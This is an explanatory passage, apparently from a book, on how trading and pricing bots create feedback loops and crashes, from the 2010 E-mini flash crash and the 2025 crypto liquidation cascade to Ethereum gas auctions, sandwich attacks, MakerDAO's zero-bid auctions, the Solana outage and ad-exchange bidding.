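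At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group reported that just before the pause, the price had dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Some of these sales came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. A stop order that lowers the price can set off the next one. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, checks whether a chain of such orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 points.

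During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Trading resumed at about 1,056.50, and the price then rose by more than 40 points while the fund's program was still selling. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported at the time that investigators found one firm had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51.

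Between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., the recovery was slow to reach many individual shares because the market makers' bots, which normally offered to buy and sell them, had stopped. Many were set to pause automatically if prices moved too far. The people in charge then had to decide whether the prices were real or the data feed was faulty, and how much more risk their firms could take. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some trades. If an exchange cancelled only the purchase, a firm that had bought at $10 and resold at $30 would still owe the shares. Some market makers offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and others withdrew.

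Some brokers added to the problem by sending orders from small customers, which they normally filled themselves, to the exchanges, where there were hardly any buyers.

### Shares for a cent

Without market makers, some shares traded at prices at which nobody had meant to trade. Exchanges required some market makers to keep offers to buy and sell in place at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply with placeholder offers, called stub quotes, to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. These resemble the placeholder prices set by shops that are out of stock, but a program could accept a stub quote within milliseconds.

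Suppose a share normally costs $40, and the only offers to buy are one for 200 shares at $39.98, one for 300 at $39.50, and a stub quote at one cent. A customer enters a market order, which has no price limit, to sell 600 shares. The first 500 sell for almost the usual price, and the last 100 sell for one cent each, or one dollar in total.

Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell this way from nearly $40 to a cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000 because buy orders without a price limit reached the stub quotes for selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled these trades, which covered 5.5 million shares.

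The cut-off was arbitrary for anyone close to it. A customer who had sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, while one who had sold for $17 had to accept the loss. Extreme prices were rare even during the worst twenty minutes. Regulators reported that about two billion shares traded in that time, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of the 2:40 price. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the drop.

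### How trading volume paced the selling

The fund's program used trading volume to measure liquidity. This works fairly well on most days, since a busy market can usually absorb a larger sale. But volume counts every trade, including those in which one bot buys a contract and immediately sells it to another. The more often bots trade contracts with each other, the faster the program sells, and the bots then buy some of the contracts it sells and trade those too.

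A simplified example shows how strong this loop can become. Suppose that trading unrelated to the program always comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute before it reaches somebody who keeps it. Then:

contracts sold = 0.09 × last minute's volume

this minute's volume = 20,000 + *n* × contracts sold

Starting from a volume of 20,000, the program sells the following amounts:

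| Times each contract changes hands (*n*) | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,195 | 2,195 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 3,733 | 3,913 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 10,560 | no limit |

The loop multiplies each minute's volume by 0.09 × *n*, where *n* is the number of times each contract changes hands. As with the two sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, the outcome depends on whether this multiplier is above or below 1. It exceeds 1 when *n* is more than about eleven. Below that, the program's sales rise and then level off. The number of people who want to own the contracts is the same in every row.

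The real feedback loop was probably well below the runaway level. Every trade has two sides, a buyer and a seller. If a fund sells to one high-frequency trader, who sells to another, who sells to a pension fund, the three trades have six sides, and high-frequency traders account for four of them. If the two funds had traded directly, there would have been one trade. So when high-frequency traders make up two-thirds of the trading, volume is three times what it would be without them, and when they make up one-third, it is 1.5 times as high.

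High-frequency traders accounted for one-third of trading volume between 2:41 and 2:44, so their passing contracts around made the program sell roughly 1.5 times as fast as it otherwise would have. In the last fourteen seconds, their share was about half, which raised the factor to about two. Both estimates would be higher if they included other bots that bought and quickly resold. A third was also a normal share for these traders, so the feedback loop existed every day, and a program like this one would always have sold somewhat too fast.

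The program's lack of any price condition probably did more harm. Volume also rises when investors panic, whoever they are trading with, so the program sold faster just as buyers were leaving. A rule such as "stop if the price has fallen 2 percent in five minutes" would have stopped the program before the worst of the crash.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

The regulators' report treated the fund's program as the main trigger and gave high-frequency traders a secondary role. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined those traders more closely. The regulators' report had drawn partly on an early version of this research. The researchers had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, covering more than 15,000 accounts and showing which account was on each side of a trade.

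The researchers classified firms that buy and sell throughout the day by their trading on the three days before the crash, so that their behavior during the crash wouldn't affect the categories. They looked for accounts that traded a lot but never held much, and called the sixteen most active ones High Frequency Traders and the others, 189 on an average day, Market Makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed when the price changed.

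While prices were falling on 6 May, the High Frequency Traders behaved almost exactly as they had on the previous days, but the Market Makers changed their behavior. Neither group could have absorbed the 75,000 contracts that the fund wanted to sell. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500.

In slides on an early version of the research, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash". The traders may still have affected it. A firm that always sells its holdings within minutes does no harm on a day with many buyers, but it adds to the selling when there are few.

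High Frequency Traders were also good at taking the last offers at a price before it moved, a habit that would have mattered more in a thin market. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34 percent of the sales that took up a waiting offer to buy. Their share rose to 55 percent for the last 100 contracts before the best offer ran out and the price dropped, then fell to 15 percent just afterwards. The pattern was similar on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues considered it closer to sniping at slower traders' outdated offers than to traditional market making.

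The data contained only completed trades, not cancelled orders, so the researchers could not tell who withdrew offers to buy, or when.

### Was the fund's sale large enough to matter?

The day after the regulators' report came out, CME Group (2010) objected that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume of 5.7 million. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the fund made less than 5 percent of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME added that the fund had entered its orders in small amounts, and that nobody else in the market knew how many contracts it planned to sell.

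CME owned the exchange and set its rules, so it had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but nobody has seriously disputed these figures. The comparison with the day's volume is the weakest of them, because much of that volume came from traders who bought contracts and did not keep them. Comparing the fund's sale with demand from investors who kept their contracts is more useful. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, while the price was falling, investors who ended the day with far fewer contracts sold 33,944 more than were bought by investors who ended it with far more. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts in the same thirteen minutes. Without the fund's sale, buying and selling by these investors would have been roughly in balance, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way.

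The 5 percent figure is a stronger objection, though the program's design may explain part of it. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading fell whenever trading sped up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share dropped to 4.5 percent. Still, other traders made at least 95 percent of the sales during the worst of the crash. The fund also sold some 40,000 contracts after the pause, and the price rose anyway because buyers had returned. The sale therefore better explains why the sharp fall began than why the price fell so far.

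According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data company Nanex raised a different objection, that the fund never used market orders, which execute immediately, and only posted offers for others to accept. If so, the fund could hardly have pushed the price down by using up the waiting offers to buy. In response, Kirilenko and colleagues cited Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders.

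### Separate markets

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, instead blame a breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and the funds that track the same index. The two should always have nearly the same price, so if the E-mini becomes cheaper, arbitrage firms buy it and sell the funds. A large seller of E-minis therefore normally reaches buyers in both markets. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone, and the same sale lowers the price much further.

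The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. This order of events fits the researchers' explanation, but firms might also have stopped arbitrage because they could already see that something was wrong. The researchers' account is compatible with the regulators', since it explains why a large sale did so much damage that afternoon.

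Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), he listed nervous markets, disappearing liquidity, the fund's program, and the firms that carried the selling from one market into others.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police acting on a US request arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. They alleged that he had used a modified trading program to spoof for years, including on the day of the crash, and that his spoofing had contributed to the shortage of buyers. The 2010 report had not mentioned him.

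Spoofing is especially effective against bots that use the order book as an input. Suppose a bot predicts the price from the ratio of waiting sell orders to buy orders. A spoofer adds several large sell orders slightly above the current price, where nobody is likely to accept them yet. The bot then predicts a lower price and lowers its own offers. The spoofer can buy at the lower price and then cancel the sell orders.

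Sarao's false orders may have made a weak market slightly weaker on 6 May, but they are unlikely to have caused the crash. Prosecutors said the orders at times came to about $200 million and made up more than a fifth of all waiting sell orders. Orders of that size were large enough to affect programs that reacted to the order book. But Sarao was one seller among many that day, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His program also stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest fall.

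In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The plea established that he deceived other traders, but no court had to decide how much he contributed to the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement.

### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

The largest similar collapse in recent years took place on cryptocurrency exchanges. On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced high tariffs on Chinese goods. According to FTI Consulting figures cited in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), Bitcoin fell to 18 percent below its record price, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours.

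In a liquidation, an exchange closes a customer's position without asking. Many customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, and deposit only a small part of the amount they bet. Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 to bet $100,000 that bitcoin will rise. A 10 percent fall would use up the whole deposit. To avoid covering further losses, the exchange sells earlier, perhaps after a 9 percent fall, as in an example in *Autodeleveraging* (2025).

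The $19 billion is the full size of the positions, so customers lost much less. If each had deposited a tenth of their position's value, the deposits would have totaled $1.9 billion.

Liquidations form a feedback loop because each forced sale lowers the price, which can bring the next customer to the point of liquidation. The fund's program in 2010 did not react to the price at all, whereas here the falling price itself produces more sales. If each dollar of forced sales leads to another 80 cents on average, and each of those dollars to another 80 cents, an initial $1 billion grows to:

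$1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $5 billion

If each dollar of liquidations triggered more than one further dollar, sales would grow until there was nothing left to liquidate. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) classifies the cascade as subcritical, meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one more on average. The cascade amplified the shock from the tariff news but would have died out eventually. The finding comes from a single crash because the study's detailed trading records begin in May 2025.

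Bitcoin's price movements gave little warning of the liquidation cascade. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested whether the price had become slower to recover from small disturbances, which some theories predict before a collapse. Only four of the 39 versions of the test showed such a change. In the part of the market studied, liquidations of customers who had bet on rising prices jumped to $1.05 billion, from about $130 million the day before. Almost a quarter of all open positions disappeared during the cascade.

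### When the exchange closes the winning side

A liquidation needs a buyer, and if the price falls too fast, the exchange may find one only after the customer's deposit is gone. The exchange then covers the remaining loss from an insurance fund. When that fund runs out, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, forcibly closing positions on the winning side so that they don't owe money they don't have. A customer who had bet on a falling price loses the position and any further profit from it.

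Most exchanges use a ranking popularized by the exchange BitMEX to choose which customers' positions to close, starting with the most profitable and most heavily leveraged. Several exchanges had to do this at the same time on 10 October, which *Autodeleveraging* describes as the largest use of the method so far.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted $2.047 billion of positions closed this way during the day on one exchange, Hyperliquid. Three waves, of $177 million, $93 million and $387 million, came between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. The first mainly affected smaller coins, while the third reached bitcoin and ether. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* puts the start of the price collapse at about 20:50, so customers had less than half an hour to react before the first wave.

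Auto-deleveraging can also drive out market makers. A market maker often holds opposite positions on two exchanges so that losses on one offset gains on the other. If prices fall and auto-deleveraging closes the profitable position, the market maker is left with the losing one, whose losses keep growing. The market maker must then sell into the falling market or accept the risk, and has a strong reason to stop offering to buy. A safeguard for one exchange can therefore reduce liquidity on all of them. This probably contributed to the shortage of buyers in October, but no regulator has published a reconstruction of market makers' behaviour like the one for 2010.

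Further liquidations occurred at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, because it valued customers' collateral at the prices on its own exchange. Customers could use several tokens as collateral, including USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. A customer whose deposit of 10,000 USDe was suddenly worth $6,500 could lose a position that would have survived at the prices on other exchanges.

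Binance later said it had paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation. It also said crypto prices had hit their low around 21:20 UTC, and the worst fall in these tokens had started after 21:36. If that is right, Binance's valuation method made the losses worse but did not start the crash. Binance had a reason to want the collapse to look market-wide, but the time of the low is consistent with the waves on Hyperliquid.

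After the 2010 flash crash, regulators could reconstruct the trading, and stock exchanges jointly cancelled the most extreme trades. Crypto exchanges, by contrast, had no shared trading pause, and each decided for itself whom to compensate.

### Could an online shop have a flash crash?

Online shops lack the speed and constant resale that made the 2010 crash possible. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall lasted about four and a half minutes, so a seller who reprices every twenty minutes could have changed a price at most once in that time. Most shoppers keep what they buy, and resale is slow because an item such as a used book has to be mailed to each new owner.

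A loop based on volume is still possible on a smaller scale. If a reader buys a book from a seller without stock, who orders it from a second seller, who also has none and orders it from a third, the reader's purchase counts as three sales. A repricer that raises prices when sales go up would respond to all three. There is no documented case of this causing a price spiral.

A product page with few sellers resembles an order book without buyers. *The Making of a Fly* had only two new copies listed, so no other new copy was available at a normal price when the two bots raised theirs to an absurd level. A program that must buy immediately and has no price limit will accept the cheapest remaining offer, even if that offer is a placeholder, just as market orders executed at stub quotes.

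In IT Brew's article, Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former corporate finance consultant, imagined one such scenario, in which a retailer's language-model agents have a rule to order a year's stock from China and to search a marketplace of suppliers for the best price. If tariff news makes many retailers' agents do this at once, prices could jump. He pointed out that those marketplaces have no circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. This is a guess by someone outside the exchange business, but like the E-mini crash, it combines a large order that has to go through with a shortage of parties on the other side.

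Slower trading does not necessarily reduce losses if nobody can stop it. In 2010 the exchange paused the E-mini within about half a second of the final drop, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades. RepricerExpress took about an hour to stop sending its one-penny prices, and nobody could cancel the orders that had already shipped. To reverse such sales, a shop has to ask thousands of customers to return the goods, whereas an exchange can reverse a trade by correcting its records.

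## Bots competing on blockchain markets

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Unlike a stock exchange, it has no operator who can cancel a bad trade, so once the computers have accepted a trade, it normally stays in the ledger, even if it came from a typing error. Bots that trade on blockchains compete largely over whose trade enters the ledger first.

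### Why bots pay to be first

On the Ethereum blockchain, a trade begins as a transaction, a signed message passed between computers on the network. It waits in a public pool called the mempool until someone puts it into a block, a batch of transactions that the network carries out in a fixed order. Until 2022, miners assembled the blocks, about one every 15 seconds. While a transaction waits, anyone can read it and calculate what it will do.

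The sender of each transaction also offers a fee, which is the amount of gas used times a price per unit that the sender chooses. Gas measures how much computing the transaction needs. Senders state gas prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Miners kept the fees, so they usually put the transactions with the highest gas prices first.

The order of transactions matters because only one trader can take a given offer. Suppose one person offers to sell a token for 2 ether and another offers to buy it for 3. A bot can buy and resell the token in a single transaction, gaining 1 ether minus the fee. If either half fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, so the bot can't get stuck with the token. If a second bot tries the same trade a moment later, it fails because the offers are gone, but the bot still pays a fee.

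### Eighty-five bids in fourteen seconds

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded bots bidding against each other for the same opportunity, in contests they named priority gas auctions. They used monitoring computers in several countries to collect nine months of bids. Most of these bids never reach the blockchain because each new bid replaces the one before.

Two bots fought a bidding war on 15 November 2018 after somebody offered to buy Free Coin, an obscure token, at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. Buying the token from a cheaper seller cost 0.14 ether and reselling it brought in 0.93 ether, a gain of about 0.79 ether, which researchers valued at $267. Each bot opened with a gas price of about 25 gwei. Within 14 seconds they had made 85 bids between them, the last at 8,856 gwei.

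As with *The Making of a Fly*, the recorded figures are enough to work out both bots' rules. One bot raised its own bid by 15 percent each time, and 42 raises of that size take a bid from 25 gwei to precisely 8,856. After the opening bids, each of the other bot's listed bids is 0.2 percent above one of the first bot's. The bids doubled about every 1.4 seconds, while the book's price took about three days to double.

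The bot that bid 0.2 percent more won. The block included the 134 gwei bid it had made about five seconds into the auction, which cost it only 0.015 ether. Both bots kept raising their bids for about eight more seconds, presumably because the finished block had not yet reached them. Blocks arrived at random intervals, so the miner might just as well have used later bids. The table shows what the bots would have paid in that case, assuming each used as much gas as in the real auction.

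| Time of the bids in the block | Winner's gas price (gwei) | Winner's fee (ether) | Winner's profit (ether) | Loser's fee (ether) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 seconds (actual) | 134 | 0.015 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| Just under 13.4 seconds | 5,835 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| About 13.5 seconds | 7,716 | 0.87 | −0.08 | 0.26 |

At 5,835 gwei, the winner's fee is 84 percent of the prize. Together, the two bots pay the miner 0.86 ether to compete for a prize of 0.79 ether. A tenth of a second later, the winner loses money too.

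Bidding more than the prize was worth was not necessarily a programming error. At 7,716 gwei, winning costs a bot 0.08 ether, compared with about 0.26 for losing. With these amounts of gas, winning remains the better outcome up to about 9,900 gwei, which neither bot reached. Game theorists use the term "dollar auction" for a contest in which the losers also pay. Here the loser paid about 30 percent of what the same bid would have cost if it had won, because a failed transaction uses less gas.

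Each of these bots had to try to hold the highest bid at every moment, because nobody knew when the next block would come. eBay snipers know when an auction ends, so they can wait until the closing seconds to bid.

Across nearly 139,000 profit opportunities, the winning bot kept a median of 65 percent of its revenue after fees, and most opportunities had only one bidder. The 65 percent figure leaves out the fees bots paid on failed attempts, so their real profits were lower.

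Over time, the bots' raises converged on 15 percent and on 12.5 percent, the minimum that the most common network software allowed. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move towards cooperation. In their model, two bots take turns making the smallest possible raise, and if one raises too early or by too much, the other immediately bids the prize's full value. Neither bot then gains by breaking the pattern, and more of the prize stays with the bots instead of going to miners. Small raises are only indirect evidence of cooperation, since a bot that wasn't cooperating might also choose the cheapest way to stay ahead. The researchers do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly, which would have left no auctions to record.

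The most profitable bot in the study of these auctions often took advantage of people's typing errors. People wrote to its owner on a public comment page to ask for their money back. One asked, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?" Any refund was up to the owner. The comments were anonymous, and nobody could verify the stories in them.

### Trading around someone else's order

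The Free Coin bots took advantage of offers already on an exchange, but a bot can also profit from an order that is still pending. Many blockchain exchanges are automated market makers, programs that hold a reserve of two tokens and raise the price a little after every purchase. If a customer's large purchase is pending, a bot can buy first, let the customer buy at the higher price, and then sell. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The customer still receives the token but pays more for it, up to the highest price the order allows.

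In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trading records, up to June 2026, for this pattern. On Ethereum, they found that 195 bots had carried out 1.79 million sandwiches of public orders, typically making around $10 on each. On Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain, they found 28.0 million sandwiches, which brought in $383 million before fees. To avoid mistaking ordinary frequent traders for attackers, they counted only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, most of them profitable, so the totals leave out occasional attackers.

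A bot can exploit an order without seeing it if the order is predictable. Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, keeps pending transactions hidden. In early 2025, three wallets there sold a similar amount of a token tied to ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times, almost certainly automatically. Another bot exploited this fixed schedule by placing its own trades in the blocks before and after the sales, a tactic known as sandwiching. Heimbach and colleagues counted 239 sandwiches by this bot, with a total gross profit of only $206.

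Bots that react to pending orders are also vulnerable. Someone can trap them by placing an order that looks profitable to trade around, but for a token whose code prevents the bot from selling at the expected price. The bot buys first, as it is programmed to do, and then cannot recover its money. Like spoofing on a stock exchange, the trap works because the program treats the orders it observes as genuine.

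### How private channels changed the contest

Customers who wanted to hide their orders from sandwich bots could send them privately to builders, specialists who assemble blocks. Bots, which had reason to hide their bids from one another, could do the same. In September 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who can take ready-made blocks from builders. Soon afterward, builders who rearrange transactions for profit produced 34.2 percent of blocks, and by December over 90 percent, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025).

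Heimbach and colleagues found that the public mempool's share of token trades fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to less than 20 percent in mid-2026. The rest were private, except for some the researchers could not classify because of gaps in their data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a similar estimate that 80 percent of transactions used private channels.

Bots competing for the same opportunity on Ethereum now mostly bid through block builders. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the winning transaction goes into the block, and builders filter out most losing bids before the network executes them. A losing bot therefore usually avoids the fee that the loser of the Free Coin auction had to pay.

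Winners do not necessarily keep more of the prize, though. Daian and colleagues predicted in 2019 that sealed bids would become normal after the switch to validators, and worked out the consequences. If two bots want the same 0.79 ether and each can make only one secret bid, each has to offer nearly the whole amount, because the other could beat a lower bid by offering slightly more.

An accident of the network provides a useful test. Occasionally somebody publishes a block and the network discards it, usually because it came too late. The private orders in that block are then public, although they still have to wait for a new block. Some of these orders also show up in the mempool, where any bot can find them, while others are visible only to bots that search discarded blocks. Heimbach and colleagues compared sandwiches of the two kinds:

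| Where bots could find the order | Sandwiches with known fees | Share of gross profit spent on fees | Median profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the discarded block | 592 | 11% | $37.31 |
| Also in the public mempool | 586 | 76% | $0.01 |

Fewer bots searched the discarded blocks, and one bot made 55 percent of the attacks on orders visible only there. Where many bots competed, the median attack earned one cent. The two sets of orders may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that competition is the most likely explanation.

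Heimbach and colleagues found that seven bots also sandwiched private orders on Ethereum, 30,607 times in total. The bots probably all belonged to one operator, since they had similar code and connected funding and deployment records. They had less control over where their trades landed, and 91.9 percent of their attacks made a profit before fees, compared with 98.9 percent of attacks on public orders. In 96 percent of the failed attacks, someone besides the victim had traded the same tokens between the bot's two trades.

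The total is probably too low, because the researchers left out bots that mainly attacked public orders. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024. It estimated that victims lost $409,237 and attackers made $293,786 in profit. That profit is nearly half of the gross profit that Heimbach and colleagues found over three years.

The private orders may have leaked through order-flow auctions. These services show customers' orders to bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards. The services then give the customer part of the proceeds. They reject bids that would harm the customer, but a bot that has read an order could try to exploit it some other way. About 63 percent of the victims' orders appeared in the records of at least one such service. This does not prove that the orders leaked there, because an order can travel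 by several routes.

One of the services, MEVBlocker, mixes decoys with the real orders it shows to bots, so the bots can't be sure which are real. That protection may have failed for customers whose orders also went through a competing service. Of the victims' orders that Heimbach and colleagues could trace, 21 percent had gone through exactly these two services, and the researchers think bots may have compared the two feeds to pick out the real orders.

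Customers also have to trust the builders, who can read private orders in full. Only a few builders are large. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Titan and Beaverbuild have each held more than half of the market at some point. Heimbach and colleagues found that the private sandwiches were not concentrated in any one builder's blocks.

### Collateral for nothing at MakerDAO

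When more bots bid in a priority gas auction, the winner keeps less of the prize. The lending system MakerDAO had the opposite problem in March 2020, when too few of its bidding bots were working.

MakerDAO lends Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Borrowers lock up collateral in accounts called vaults. At the time, the collateral was mostly ether, which had to be worth at least 150 percent of the loan. If the collateral falls below the minimum, the system auctions it for Dai. Anyone may bid, but in practice the bidders are bots called keepers. For example, a borrower might owe 1,000 Dai against just under $1,500 of ether. If keepers compete, the auction raises the 1,000 Dai and the borrower gets back much of the remaining ether. If only one keeper bids, it can offer almost nothing and take all the ether.

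On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value. People rushed to trade, and gas prices soared. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the crash triggered 4,447 auctions of collateral from around 1,200 vaults. Only about four keepers were active, each running several bots:

- The Maker Foundation's own keeper had technical problems, made worse by the congestion, and could not bid for several hours.
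- Another kept bidding until it ran out of Dai, and then needed several hours to find more.
- The other two submitted bids of practically zero, and won many auctions because nobody outbid them.

*Episode 77*, the notes of a MakerDAO community call during the crash, describes one keeper that bid close to 0 Dai and paid a gas price of 300 gwei to get its bids through. Other keepers reported that high gas prices were affecting their transactions. The prize in each auction justified a much higher fee, but a bot can compete for it only if its rules allow it to pay more and it still has Dai to bid.

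The auctions raised about 5.4 million Dai less than the system needed. To cover the gap, MakerDAO created 20,980 new units of its own token, MKR, and sold them for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each, at the expense of existing MKR holders. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the value of the ether that went to zero bids at over $8 million. That is roughly one and a half times the shortfall, which is consistent with the 150 percent collateral minimum. The difference of about $2.6 million should have gone back to borrowers. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports a similar loss of up to $2.5 million.

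Congestion also delayed the price reports that MakerDAO used to value collateral. The delay endangered borrowers who relied on bots, although MakerDAO thought it had helped borrowers by giving them more time. DeFi Saver (2020) ran bots that repaid part of a customer's loan when the collateral fell below a chosen level, usually 170 to 175 percent of the debt. After a two-hour gap in price reports, MakerDAO's price for ether was due to drop from $166 straight to $136. A vault with 175 percent collateral at the old price would have had 143 percent at the new one, skipping the whole range in which the bot could act and going directly to auction. DeFi Saver warned that this was about to happen to 80 of 280 vaults.

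Some people suspected a coordinated attack, but MakerDAO said the evidence was too weak to confirm or rule it out. The losses could have happened without one, since a single keeper that won with a bid of zero had a strong incentive to do it again. Later that day, other keepers obtained more Dai, dealt with the congestion and began to outbid the zero bids. MKR holders also voted to adjust the auctions to what Ethereum could handle.

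### The race that stopped Solana

On 30 April 2022, bots competing for newly issued tokens halted the Solana network. The tokens were NFTs, one-of-a-kind items that people often buy to resell. Their creators sold them at a fixed price through a popular program called Candy Machine, so whoever got a request in first received the token. Buyers also couldn't pay for a better place in Solana's queue at the time, so a bot could improve its chances only by being faster or sending more requests.

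Sending more requests cost very little. If a token is worth $100 more than its issue price and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, bots can make a million attempts before they have spent as much as they could gain. At a dollar per attempt, they could make only a hundred.

The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) describes how competing bots brought down the network. The network received about 6 million transactions a second, and individual computers received more than 100 gigabits of data a second. Validators, the computers that confirm Solana's blocks, vote on which version of the latest records to keep. Too few of their votes got through, so they could not discard the abandoned versions, which piled up until the validators ran out of memory and crashed. Block production stopped at about 20:30 UTC, and the validators' operators had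 to restart the network together seven hours later.

The Foundation found no evidence of a deliberate attack. Each bot was only trying to buy a token, and none could succeed once the network stopped. In the Free Coin auction, the bots mainly risked their own profits, and at MakerDAO the missing bids cost borrowers and MKR holders money. The race on Solana also harmed people who had no interest in the new tokens, because nobody could pay or trade on the network until it restarted.

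Solana had a similar outage in September 2021 that lasted 17 hours. Its developers had improved the network since then, but the bots' traffic had grown even faster than the network's capacity. In April the network kept running until the number of requests was about a hundred times the September level.

The Foundation planned to replace the system computers used to send transactions to one another with one that let them control the flow. It also wanted to guarantee validators a share of the traffic in proportion to their stake, the currency they had committed to the network. A third change would let users pay an extra fee for priority, which would bring back some of Ethereum's bidding, but only among people who want the same token or account. CoinDesk (2022) reported that Metaplex, the company behind Candy Machine, had announced a penalty of 0.01 SOL, Solana's currency, for each botting attempt.

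Bots have continued to compete by volume on other cheap, fast networks. In the first quarter of 2025, bots searching for opportunities used over half of the computing capacity in blocks on Base and on Optimism, a similar network, according to Wang and colleagues. Only 6 to 12 percent of their attempts led to a trade. Bots may still compete this way when they can pay for priority. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that bots on such networks rarely paid extra and sent duplicate transactions instead, probably because a higher fee did not reliably get them a better place in the order.

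Adding capacity mostly attracted more of these speculative transactions. As Base expanded its blocks between March 2024 and June 2025, the capacity they used grew 184-fold, compared with 11-fold for all other transactions. Base later introduced a minimum fee and raised it several times. Speculative use of capacity fell by 28 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, although Wang and colleagues caution that the fee may not have been the only cause.

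## Automated advertisers paying for automated audiences

A flood of automated requests can earn money on an advertising exchange, because advertisers' bots pay for every view and cannot directly detect whether a person was looking. The bots that flooded Solana, by contrast, gained nothing once the network stopped.

Search engines auction positions beside a search term, where bots once drove each other's bids up and down in cycles. An ad exchange sells something smaller, namely one space on one page for one visitor. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of eight men accused of advertising fraud outlines how a sale works:

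1. Somebody opens a web page with space for an ad. Software that works for the publisher, called a supply-side platform, offers the space at auction.
2. The offer comes with data, such as the page's address, the size of the space and the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and gives its rough location.
3. Advertisers' bots, which run on demand-side platforms, decide whether to bid and how much.
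4. The winner's ad loads with the page. The whole auction takes milliseconds and ends before the page appears.

Advertisers commonly pay a lump sum for a campaign, while publishers earn a set amount for each view or click. The firms in between charge fees, so a fake view earns them as much as a real one until someone discovers it.

### When the viewer is a program

The winning bot pays for a viewer inferred from data. An IP address suggests a home in Texas, a social media login suggests a real person, and mouse movement suggests that the person is attentive. A program can produce all of these signals, and the advertiser's reports will then count its visits as successful views.

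Automated bidding can favour such visits. Suppose an advertiser's bot pays $10 per thousand video views and moves its budget to wherever a completed view is cheapest. On a real news site, 40 percent of visitors watch to the end, so each completed view costs 2.5 cents. On a fake page, a program completes 90 percent of the videos, so each costs 1.1 cents. The bot moves money to the fake page, and the campaign appears to improve because its cost per completed view falls.

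Sales figures could reveal the problem, but companies that advertise cars or hospitals do not expect viewers to buy anything that day. Like the repricers that set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a bot that bids this way gets no information from actual customers.

### Methbot and 3ve

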